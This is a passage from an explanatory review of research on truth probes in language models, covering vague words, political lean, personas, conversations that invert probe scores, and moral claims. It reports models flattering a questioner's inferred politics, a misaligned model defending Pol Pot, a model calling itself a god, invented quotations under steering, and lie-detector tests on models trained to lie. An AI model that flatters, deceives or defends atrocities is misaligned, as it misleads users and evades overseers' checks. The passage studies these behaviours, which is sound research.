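| Field's credence, if Adam is certainly borderline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| How many people would say "true" | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not asked |

The last row uses Alxatib and Pelletier's figures for the slightly taller man. A probe's scores aren't necessarily credences, so the shape of each curve matters more than the exact numbers.

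The researcher would train the probe on settled facts, including statements with "not", "and" and "or", and leave out every sentence about height. Otherwise the probe might only be interpolating between short and tall men from its training data. The researcher would then check that the probe correctly classifies statements about men of 160 and 200 cm before interpreting its scores for the men in between. The main series has only 492 statements, four for each combination of 41 heights and three comparison classes (men in general, jockeys and basketball players).

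"Tall" is a good word to start with because it depends only on height. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm and may still be vague once we choose one of these. A middling score for "harmful" could come from ambiguity about the kind of harm or from vagueness within one kind.

The experiment needs three controls:

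- **A precise word.** The researcher repeats the series with "taller than 180 cm". If the scores rise just as gradually, the slope doesn't come from vagueness. "Taller than 180 cm and not taller than 180 cm" should score near 0 at every height. If it doesn't, the probe can't handle contradictions, and its scores for "tall and not tall" are uninterpretable.
- **An unknown height.** The researcher describes Ben and the group he came from, then scores the same four statements about him. On all three philosophical accounts, they should get 0.4, 0.6, 0 and 1.
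- **A different comparison class.** The curve should move towards lower heights for jockeys and greater ones for basketball players. If it stays put, the probe is probably responding to the number. Human judgments do shift in this way: in the data that Kenneweg and colleagues collected, the time covered by a word like "just" depended heavily on whether the event was brushing one's teeth or getting married.

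Suppose the probe passes the checks on clear cases and precise words. If its scores for "tall" and "not tall" add up to about 1 at every height, and its score for the contradiction stays near 0, the scores behave like ordinary credences. The model would then be representing Adam's case much like Ben's.

If the contradiction "tall and not tall" scores low for clear cases and about 0.5 for borderline ones, the scores fit Schiffer's and Smith's accounts, but they also resemble human speech. If the contradiction scores above one of its parts, that would suggest the scores reflect human speech, since neither account allows it. Combining unrelated vague words, as in "A man who is 178 cm tall and 60 years old is tall and old", would also help separate these explanations. It avoids the possibility that "tall and not tall" has become an idiom for "borderline". If the parts score 0.4 and 0.5, Schiffer's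 and Smith's rules predict 0.4 for the whole sentence, while multiplying probabilities gives 0.2.

Field's account predicts that the scores for "tall" and "not tall" will add up to much less than 1 for borderline men, while the score for "tall or not tall" stays near 1. The comparison with Ben, whose height is unknown, is essential because if his scores also add up to much less than 1, the probe may be giving low scores to anything unsettled.

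One could run the same test on a three-way probe, but a probe trained on statements about invented towns might detect only unfamiliar names. Adding borderline men to its training set with the label "neither" would make the test circular, because the probe would have been trained to give that answer.

### Theories that the scores can't separate

Some theories predict the same scores. Edgington's degrees of truth combine like probabilities, so a probe that tracked them would give Adam the same four scores as one that tracked credence about a hidden cut-off. Field's pattern would also appear if a probe gave high scores only to statements that are true on every acceptable cut-off, as a supervaluationist might want.

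Schiffer's and Smith's accounts are hard to tell apart even when a man's height is uncertain. Suppose Carl is equally likely to be 178 or 200 cm tall. Smith's formula gives "Carl is tall" 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Schiffer would count 0.5 of ordinary partial belief and 0.2 of the vagueness-related kind separately. But a probe that returned their sum would also give 0.7, so distinguishing the two accounts would require a probe with two outputs.

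Probe scores also can't show which theory of vagueness is true. A model might treat "Adam is tall" as indeterminate because many people write about men of borderline height that way. An epistemicist could reply that the model and those people are both wrong about how "tall" works.

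## Whose view does a probe report on a disputed empirical claim?

"Human activity is warming the climate" and "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" both divide the American public, but only the second divides experts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. In a 2013 University of Chicago poll of leading economists, about a third agreed that a $9 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third disagreed, and about a quarter were uncertain.

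A low score for the climate claim is therefore a mistake, but we can't tell whether a low score for the minimum wage claim is one, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. That score could reflect the model's credence, the side most texts take, or the side its current persona would take.

### How disputed claims get their labels

When experts have settled a question, researchers can use the experts' answer as the label. For political statements, they often copy the verdicts of fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes.

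Those two organisations rarely contradict each other. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared about 22,000 of their articles and found 749 claims that both had checked. After allowing for small differences between the rating scales, it found only one conflict. But the overlap is small, so the labels in a dataset depend heavily on which claims each organisation chooses to check.

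Fact-checkers have limited time, so they give priority to claims that might spread widely or do harm. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, studied this choice using 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. In this collection, false statements were 20% more likely than true ones to mention a politician, 88.1% more likely to mention a Democrat and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican. The politicians mentioned may be the targets of the statements rather than the people who made them.

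Falsehoods about Democrats may be more common, or fact-checkers may pick them more often. Distinguishing these explanations would require a random sample of political statements, which fact-checkers don't collect. Either way, a probe trained on fact-checkers' verdicts could gain accuracy by giving lower scores to any statement that names a Democrat.

PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", while most probes need two labels. Chuai and colleagues followed earlier research in counting "half true" as false, and their results barely changed when they left out the mixed ratings. However, a probe trained with "half true" labelled as false would learn to put partly accurate statements in the same class as complete inventions.

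Neither "true" nor "false" suits a claim that divides experts. A researcher could instead record the share of experts who accept it, but a probe trained on those numbers would learn to predict expert opinion. The researcher could also record which political side would endorse the claim, and test whether a probe trained on plain facts favours one side.

### The same probes under different personas

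Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, took this last approach. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write 9,192 statements based on 1,149 Wikipedia articles about uncontroversial subjects. Each true statement has a false version that differs in a small detail. For example, one statement describes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film, and its false version describes it as a romantic comedy. They kept the 1,840 statements from 230 of the articles for testing. They also built a set of 8,000 first-person actions, half acceptable, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is ill, and half unacceptable, such as lying about being ill to avoid a shift.

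They trained three kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate versions for truth and for morality:

- **A learned linear probe** applies logistic regression to the whole activation.
- **A feature probe** applies logistic regression to eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into components that are easier to interpret.
- **A word probe** compares an activation with the model's activations for words such as "true" and "accurate" or "false" and "mistaken". It has less opportunity to learn accidental differences in wording between the true and false training statements.

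Kozlowski and colleagues trained the probes with no system prompt, which is an instruction placed before a conversation. They then applied the unchanged probes to 360 controversial factual claims on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and COVID-19. They also tested 300 controversial actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. They ran each item with no system prompt, with "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", and with "Respond as an American conservative Republican".

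Half the items in each set are labeled as claims liberals would endorse, and half as claims conservatives would endorse. These labels are GPT-5-mini's predictions rather than results from a voter survey, and they don't indicate which claims are true.

The three truth probes were 94% to 99% accurate on the plain facts with no persona. Accuracy stayed high under both political personas, except that the feature probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

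The probes' scores on controversial claims changed with the persona. With no persona, the probes scored most of the liberal factual claims as true, with a median score of 0.86 for the learned linear probe and 0.68 for the feature probe. The liberal persona raised these medians to 0.98 and 0.75. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 0.5 for all three probes. The conservative claims scored much higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but even then many scored as untrue. This matches the model's answers, which rarely denied climate change even under the conservative persona.

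Such shifts look smaller than they are when scores are near 1. Going from 0.86 to 0.98 takes the same movement along the truth direction as going from 0.5 to 0.89. The feature probe's rise from 0.68 to 0.75 corresponds to a rise from 0.5 to only 0.59.

The morality probes were about 99% accurate on ordinary actions. With no persona, they already scored nearly all the liberal stances as acceptable, so the liberal persona could hardly raise those scores. The median score for the conservative stances ranged across probes from 0.03 to 0.21 under the liberal persona and from 0.67 to 0.97 under the conservative one.

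### What changes when the persona changes

Truth doesn't depend on the system prompt. If a factual claim is either true or false, and its score crosses 0.5 when only the persona changes, the probe has misclassified it under one of the two personas. The usual accuracy test would miss this, because the same probes still did well on claims about films and geography.

Kozlowski and colleagues traced the shift to how personas rearrange the model's activations. They measured where each of 9,493 common words lies between "liberal" and "conservative", and between "good" and "bad". With no persona, the two measures had almost no correlation (0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79).

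They also trained simple word models on separate collections of liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these two models correlated with the differences between the personas, at an average of 0.64 across eight language models. A probe's score under a political persona may therefore partly reflect how that side writes.

The probes may also be detecting the model's planned answer, since they read the activation at the last token before the response. The experiment doesn't distinguish the planned answer from a belief the model holds while playing the role.

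Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test with the linear and word probes on seven more models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Gaps between the personas again appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. One significant difference went in the wrong direction, for the linear truth probe on the conservative claims in the smallest Gemma model. The significance tests treated each topic as a unit, which was sensible because the 30 statements about a topic aren't independent evidence, but this leaves only 12 units for the factual claims.

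### The lean with no persona

The scores without a persona favour the liberal side, although they look more neutral. The model's answers also tend to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones.

This lean could partly reflect accurate scoring. One of the conservative claims is that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election. Courts and election officials rejected that claim, so a low score for it is correct. Since the dataset has no truth labels, we can't tell how much of the lean comes from claims like this one and how much from claims that are unresolved.

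Training to follow instructions may also contribute. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that the untuned versions of several models were near neutral politically and the instruction-tuned versions were further left. All eight models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested are instruction-tuned.

A prompt without a persona may still suggest something about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default but moved towards the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. This shift was eight times as large as the shift in the other direction, and it was larger in models that leaned further left by default. The paper concludes that the default lean is partly an adjustment to the kind of person who seems to be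 asking. It measured the models' answers, and a similar test on probe scores would show whether activations shift in the same way.

### Training on plain facts can also produce a lean

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a political lean in reward models trained only to prefer true statements. Reward models score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Unlike training a truth probe, training a reward model changes the language model it is built from, but both can learn from plain facts and then score political statements.

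Fulay and colleagues took three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models that had only been pretrained, and trained each size separately on four collections of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, science questions, facts about people and things from Wikipedia, and obvious facts written by other models. To test the 12 combinations, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements received higher average rewards in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with model size.

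The political lean varied by topic. With the general lean added to each topic's own effect, left-leaning statements scored 0.23 reward points higher than right-leaning ones on labour unions, 0.11 higher on renewable energy and 0.07 higher on climate change. Right-leaning statements scored 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation.

The lean remained after Fulay and colleagues removed its most obvious potential cause, **political content in the training data**, before training. They had found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) likewise found that the political content of the data used for further training made no particular difference to models' scores on a political questionnaire.

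The remaining possible explanation is the text the underlying models learned from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten leading open reward models take over values from the language models they are built on. If newspapers and textbooks often present facts alongside left-leaning positions, a model could learn to associate the two, and rewarding one could raise the score of the other. The near-neutral answers of untuned models don't rule this out, because a model can associate two things without favouring either when asked for its opinion.

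Real differences in accuracy could explain part of the lean on climate change. They explain much less of it on other topics, because many of the statements express values. One pair contrasts a woman's right to choose an abortion with the view that abortion should be illegal, and no fact about science or Wikipedia entries settles that disagreement. The largest gap in favour of the left is on labour unions, where many disputes are about what policy should be.

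**Stylistic cues** could matter if, for example, false training statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on sequences of one to three words. It showed a similar lean only when trained on the obvious facts that models had written. On the other three collections, its results were not clearly related to those of the reward models. Simple wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lean, but such a classifier can't detect tone or argument structure. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have written the left-leaning statements in a style closer to factual text.

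A literature search found no direct replication of the experiment. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to behave well will unavoidably lean left. The reversals on taxation and the death penalty suggest that any such tendency isn't uniform, at least in these reward models. The most plausible explanation for the left-leaning results that remain seems to be an association learned from the original training text, but nobody has shown this directly for these models.

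### Alice's opinion

Concern about probes that find somebody's opinion instead of the truth goes back to contrast-consistent search, the method that trains a probe without true/false labels. Collin Burns and colleagues, who introduced it, argued that few things in a model besides knowledge would have the right kind of coherence. For each question, the method compares the probe's score when the text ends in "Yes", p⁺, with its score when the text ends in "No", p⁻. It then looks for the probe with the lowest total of

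[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe returns p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that detects an even number of letters therefore gets a perfect result. Which property the method finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

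They then demonstrated the problem on film reviews. When they added "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, probes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla classified the reviews as positive or negative no better than chance. Many probes detected the added word instead. In another test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and included her opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not whether the review was positive.

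In a third test, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion on the item being tested. It showed her sorting texts by topic, and giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Contrast-consistent search produced probes that differed only in their random starting points, and almost half of them predicted Alice's answer on new texts about companies. Two other methods trained without labels still gave mostly correct answers.

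Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for the result with Alice's stated opinion, which is that the probe might only be checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. This explanation fits the company test less well, because the prompt there gives no opinion to match. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations contained the information needed to predict those labels.

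Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expected the problem to persist in better methods, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups believe. In a post about the work, they said they were more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of consistency-based methods.

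### Party before accuracy

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested this prediction in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used real political statements from PolitiFact, labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated in this dataset, so a method can't do well on one by tracking the other.

They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was factually correct and applied several probing and prompting methods. The results of almost all the methods matched political leaning better than accuracy. One of these methods was a probe trained with correct labels on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, so the problem isn't limited to methods without labels. The only exception was a group of methods that combine many candidate directions, and these didn't reliably solve the problem on other datasets.

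For the methods that use no labels, this result shows only that the scores separate left from right better than accurate from inaccurate. It doesn't show that the model treats one party's statements as true, because these methods find a direction without determining which end means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the better AUROC.

Political leaning is easy to find in activations. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A probe at layer 18 distinguished Republicans' tweets from Democrats' with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.935, but the model named the right party only 64.4% of the time when asked.

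This partisan direction also affects what the model writes about disputed facts. Tam had it complete the sentence "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". When activations were pushed to the left, the model described a study that found benefits for about 41 million workers, and when they were pushed to the right, it described one that found a cost of about $1,200 a year per family. Across the 150 prompts, the model sometimes invented quotations from real people under such interventions, so the sources it names are not evidence for either claim. If a truth direction learned from plain facts overlaps with the partisan one, a statement's politics will change its score. Measuring the angle between the two directions would be an easy first check.

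Canavan and colleagues also tested whether scores become less extreme when a claim has no objective answer. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political statements about what should happen, and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally, correct solutions would score near 1, incorrect ones near 0 and political statements near 0.5. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths problems, which would be 100% in the ideal case and 50% if the two groups had identical scores. Every method that worked without labels for these tasks stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

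In a blog post about the study, Canavan and colleagues add that one prompting method marked all the liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with correct labels for the maths statements and a target of 0.5 for the political ones did much better. But someone had to decide in advance which statements should get a target of 0.5, and the probe might simply have learned to tell politics from maths.

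### What a high score can show

A high probe score on a disputed claim means that, under the prompt used, the claim's activation lies on the same side of the probe's boundary as those of the true training statements. Repeating the test under opposing personas helps to interpret the score and doesn't require truth labels. If the score is high under one persona and low under the other, it depends at least partly on the viewpoint in the prompt. If it is high under both, the claim may be true, or both personas may share the same mistake.

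Settled claims that favour different political sides would provide a stronger test. Most economists accept that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, which is awkward for many people on the left, just as human-caused climate change is awkward for many on the right. Simplified, the predictions are:

| What the score tracks | "Human activity is warming the climate" | "Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing" | "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" |
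|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | High | Unknown |
| Expert opinion | High | High | Near 0.5 |
| The usual view on the American left | High | Low | Low |
| The usual view on the American right | Low | High | High |

High scores on both of the first two claims would count against a simple partisan explanation, especially if the pattern held across many such claims. They wouldn't show whether the probe tracks truth or expert opinion, because the two agree on settled questions. On the minimum wage, a score of 0.9 might mean the model had weighed the evidence better than the economists, or had absorbed one side's arguments. Researchers could try to distinguish these possibilities by training a model only on text from before some past scientific dispute was settled, then comparing a probe's scores with the answer experts later reached.

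## Do readings on disputed claims hold when the conversation or persona changes?

The activation at a statement's last token depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt and any earlier conversation. "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" has one activation when it stands alone, another after a news article about job losses, and a third after a long chat with a trade unionist. These activations can fall on different sides of the probe's boundary.

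Some of this movement is desirable, because whether "The children are wet" is true depends on which children the text has described. The truth of the minimum wage claim doesn't depend on the preceding text, although an article could contain evidence that should change a reader's credence.

### Premises and instructions

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much a preceding sentence changes a probe's score. They put premises in front of proposed answers to school science questions. For example, when the question is which month has New York's shortest days, the premise that December is in winter there supports the answer "December" and contradicts the answer "June".

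A logistic regression probe trained on Llama-2-7B without premises gave an average score of 0.50 when no premise came first. When premises came first, the average was 0.78 for answers they supported and 0.24 for answers they contradicted.

Irrelevant text also moved the scores. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters, then divided the resulting change in score by the change the real premises caused. The ratios averaged 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters, so random characters moved a score about as much as the real premises did. For a probe trained on examples with premises, the ratios were 0.58 and 0.52. Cases where the real premise barely changed the score can inflate these averages, although Schouten and colleagues trimmed the extreme values.

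When the text was changed to say that the supporting premises were incorrect, the average score for the supported answers fell from 0.78 to 0.59, still above 0.50. The probe's score seems to depend partly on what the text asserts and partly on what the model learned about the premise in training. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version relied more on the text's assertions than the untuned version did. Since chat models are instruction-tuned, a confident article about the minimum wage might change a probe's score even if the article's evidence is weak.

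An instruction can also change the activations without adding any information about the claim. Poulis and colleagues trained separate probes on bare statements and on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly to the versions with the question in some layers, and consistently did so for counting statements. Perpendicular directions don't always make transfer fail, because an activation with 4,096 numbers can separate true from false along several directions.

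The best layer also depends on the task. True and false statements about cities separated in the early to middle layers, while those for sums and longer counting tasks separated only in later ones. Researchers can use labelled facts to choose a layer and a prompt, but they can't check that choice on disputed claims.

### Conversations that invert the scores

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

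The margin is the probe's output for the right answer minus its output for the wrong one, summed over all questions, with outputs taken before the logistic function. If the right answer gets 2 and the wrong one gets −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these values to −1 and 1, the question adds −2 because the probe ranks the wrong answer higher.

Their first test used a prompt saying it was "opposite day", followed by two questions with wrong answers. The probe's margin on new science questions became negative, which suggested that it might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. They retrained the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, still labeling answers by whether they were true in the real world, and used this more robust version from then on.

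They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, which other researchers had published, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. In both cases, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. Gemma's own answers also changed.

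| Share of questions answered correctly | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The consciousness questions are the closest in this experiment to disputed claims, while the chakra questions have clearer answers. Lampinen and colleagues treat the model's denial of subjective experiences as factual, which some philosophers would question. The inversion on the consciousness questions therefore shows that the probe's ranking changed, but not necessarily that it became wrong.

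Several further tests help to explain the inversion:

- **Gemma's own replies.** When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the scores inverted in a similar way.
- **Two sides of an argument.** They replayed a debate between two models about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth according to which side the model was playing.
- **Stories.** After the model had supplied a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversations did.
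- **A change of role.** They added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero.
- **Smaller models.** The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker inversion, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some of them extreme. An ordinary discussion of the minimum wage might change the probe scores much less.

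### A scholar of 1500

In these conversations, the probe's scores and the model's answers changed together, but the change along the truth direction may not have caused the change in the answers. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* by asking models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500.

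With the persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The probes' scores for these falsehoods also moved towards "true". Ghosh then removed the truth direction from the activations, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, even a 13% reduction in that effect would leave the share at about 57%.

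A probe at the position of the answer did little better. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A probe can therefore predict a model's answers very well without reading the part of the activation that produces them.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing one direction may also leave other copies of the same information, which could explain why Ghosh changed little by removing a direction, while Marks and Tegmark changed a model's true-or-false labels by adding a truth direction. Adding a direction shows that it can affect the output, but not whether the model needs it, which is what removal tests.

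### Playing a character and being trained as one

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares prompted personas with trained ones. For each of 15 historical personas, it compares false statements the person would have believed with false statements the person would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light, but would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

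A prompt made Llama-3.3-70B adopt the character's identity in every test response, but the falsehoods the character believed still scored close to those he would have rejected. The prompt did lower scores less for the believed falsehoods than for the rejected ones, and this held for all 15 personas.

The study also trained models in three ways. The lightest was fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character. A heavier method, Open Character Training, involved writing a description of the character's worldview, training the model on responses that followed it, and then training it on the character's reflections about himself. The third method used harmful material, such as bad medical advice, instead of historical characters. Training on such material can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

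| Llama-3.3-70B | In-character fine-tuning | Open Character Training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the falsehoods' probe scores | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Model stood by the falsehood when challenged | 14% | 62% | 56% |
| Model reasoned from the falsehood | 35% | 70% | 82% |

The probe scores in this table are rescaled so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The first two columns cover falsehoods from the characters' eras. In the third, the probe score covers falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities, and the percentages below it cover a wider set, so this column isn't directly comparable with the others.

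The model fine-tuned as Darwin often gave up a claim while staying in character. In one example from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, it asserts that the aether exists and then, when challenged, replies "I confess I am no physicist". A model trained to be misaligned defended Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities by repeating its earlier claim almost word for word.

In both Ghosh and the June study, probe scores partly followed a prompted persona, but the effect in the June study was small. The two studies used different models, prompts and statements, so it is hard to say why. How settled a claim is may also matter. In modern texts, the aether is almost always rejected while the minimum wage is disputed, so a persona might move the minimum wage score further. That would fit the large shifts on controversial claims under political personas, but nobody seems to have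 compared settled and disputed claims under the same persona.

### Belief, make-believe or a bad fit

These results could mean that the model's beliefs change, that the probe tracks what is true within an assumed context, or that the probe's direction no longer fits the activations.

A change of belief probably doesn't explain the results from the debate about consciousness, where the scores reversed whenever the model switched sides. People don't usually change their beliefs at every turn of an argument. A change of belief is more plausible in the models that had been through character training or become misaligned, because their probe scores rose and they also defended the falsehoods and reasoned from them.

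The second explanation is that role-play works like fiction. A reader can accept that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he exists. A probe that tracked truth within the assumed context would respond to premises and follow each side of a debate. The weak effect of stories seems to count against this explanation, but the test questions came after the story had ended, when it was natural to answer about the real world, whereas in the conversations the model was still playing its role. This explanation fits Lampinen and colleagues' results best, but it doesn't explain why random characters change scores, or why the aether still scored low when the model was answering as Darwin.

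A bad fit could explain the results for the random characters. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the inverted conversations, because the same probe still ranked answers to generic questions correctly in those conversations, so the direction would have to fail only on the subject under discussion.

Further training can make an existing truth probe fit a model poorly. The June study measured the similarity between the truth directions before and after training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.58 for the misaligned Llama model and averaged 0.40 for the models with character training. After character training, a newly trained probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the characters would have rejected, but the original probe didn't detect this change. The models' answers supported the new probe's result, since these models denied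 modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test for a bad fit by training a new probe on plain facts placed at the end of the chakras conversation. If the new probe still gave inverted readings for answers to chakra questions, a general change in the truth direction couldn't be the cause.

Researchers could also train one probe on both plain factual questions and on-topic questions from several conversations, using real-world labels, and test it on a new conversation about a new subject. Success would show that the activations still contain information about real-world truth while the model plays its role. The training set must include both kinds of question, because a probe trained only on the on-topic questions, where the readings are inverted, could succeed by learning the original direction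 with its sign flipped.

To tell whether a model believes a claim or is only playing a role, researchers need to give it a task outside the role. After the chakras conversation, they could end the role-play and ask the model to check a medical leaflet that mentions chakras. Its scores and advice should return to normal if it was only playing along, but a changed belief should also affect how it checks the leaflet. The test is imperfect because the earlier conversation remains in the prompt. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt, and even on what the prompt leaves out, so clever prompting alone can't reveal what it "really thinks".

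A stronger test would use models whose beliefs researchers have verified by other means. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 such models to test lie detectors, and checked the models' hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors based on activations worked better in more capable models, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They tested for lying rather than truth, but researchers could use the same approach to train models with known beliefs about the minimum wage, then check whether a truth probe recovers those beliefs in different conversations.

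### Checking a probe during a conversation

Testing a probe only on plain facts would have missed the inversion in the chakras conversation, so stable scores on plain facts don't show that its scores on disputed claims are stable.

A better check would use settled claims about the subject of the conversation. Before interpreting a score for the minimum wage claim, a researcher could test the probe on established facts about wages and employment at several points in the same conversation. The disputed claim's score may still shift more easily than the scores for settled claims, so the researcher should also score the disputed claim at each point and with no conversation. If its score ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, reporting only an average of 0.55 would hide how much the score depends on context.

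## Can a truth probe detect whether a moral claim is true?

"Lying is wrong" has the same grammar as "Grass is green", and a truth probe will score both. But the score for the moral claim can be correct or incorrect only if the claim is true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false at all, and their theories lead to different labels for the same sentence.

### What would make "Lying is wrong" true?

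Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If lying is wrong, it would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of it. On this view, the correct label for a moral claim depends on moral facts, and a researcher can only label claims by their best judgement of those facts. A language model learns about morality from what people have written, so a probe could track moral facts only if that writing, or the model's reasoning from it, is accurate about them.

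J. L. Mackie, who defended error theory in 1977, agreed that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts but argued that no such facts exist. They would have to give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted, and Mackie thought this would make them unlike anything else in the universe. He also thought that societies' different ways of life explain their moral disagreements better than differences in how clearly they see moral facts. On his view, every claim that something is wrong is false, so "Lying is not wrong" is true on the usual reading, but only because nothing is wrong.

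An error theorist would therefore reject many of the labels in a moral dataset. Suppose half the actions in a test set are acceptable by ordinary standards and half are not, and each appears once with "This is wrong" and once with "This is not wrong". The error theorist agrees with the ordinary labels for the acceptable actions and disagrees with the rest, so a probe that matched the ordinary labels perfectly would be 50% accurate by the error theorist's labels.

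Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false relative to a moral code, such as that of a society or a speaker, so a label is incomplete unless it specifies whose code applies. If a probe gives opposite results for a claim about a disputed action under liberal and conservative personas, a realist must call one result mistaken, but a relativist can accept both. A drawback of relativism is that two people who argue about lying may not contradict each other, if each is only describing a different code.

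Expressivists deny that moral claims describe anything. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it. The word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Expressing disapproval differs from reporting it, just as "Ouch!" differs from "I am in pain". On Ayer's view, neither "true" nor "false" is a correct label for a moral claim, and a probe could at most detect the attitude that a text expresses.

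### The Frege–Geach problem

Peter Geach, who credited the idea to the logician Gottlob Frege, raised the best-known objection to expressivism. It concerns arguments like this one:

- Lying is wrong.
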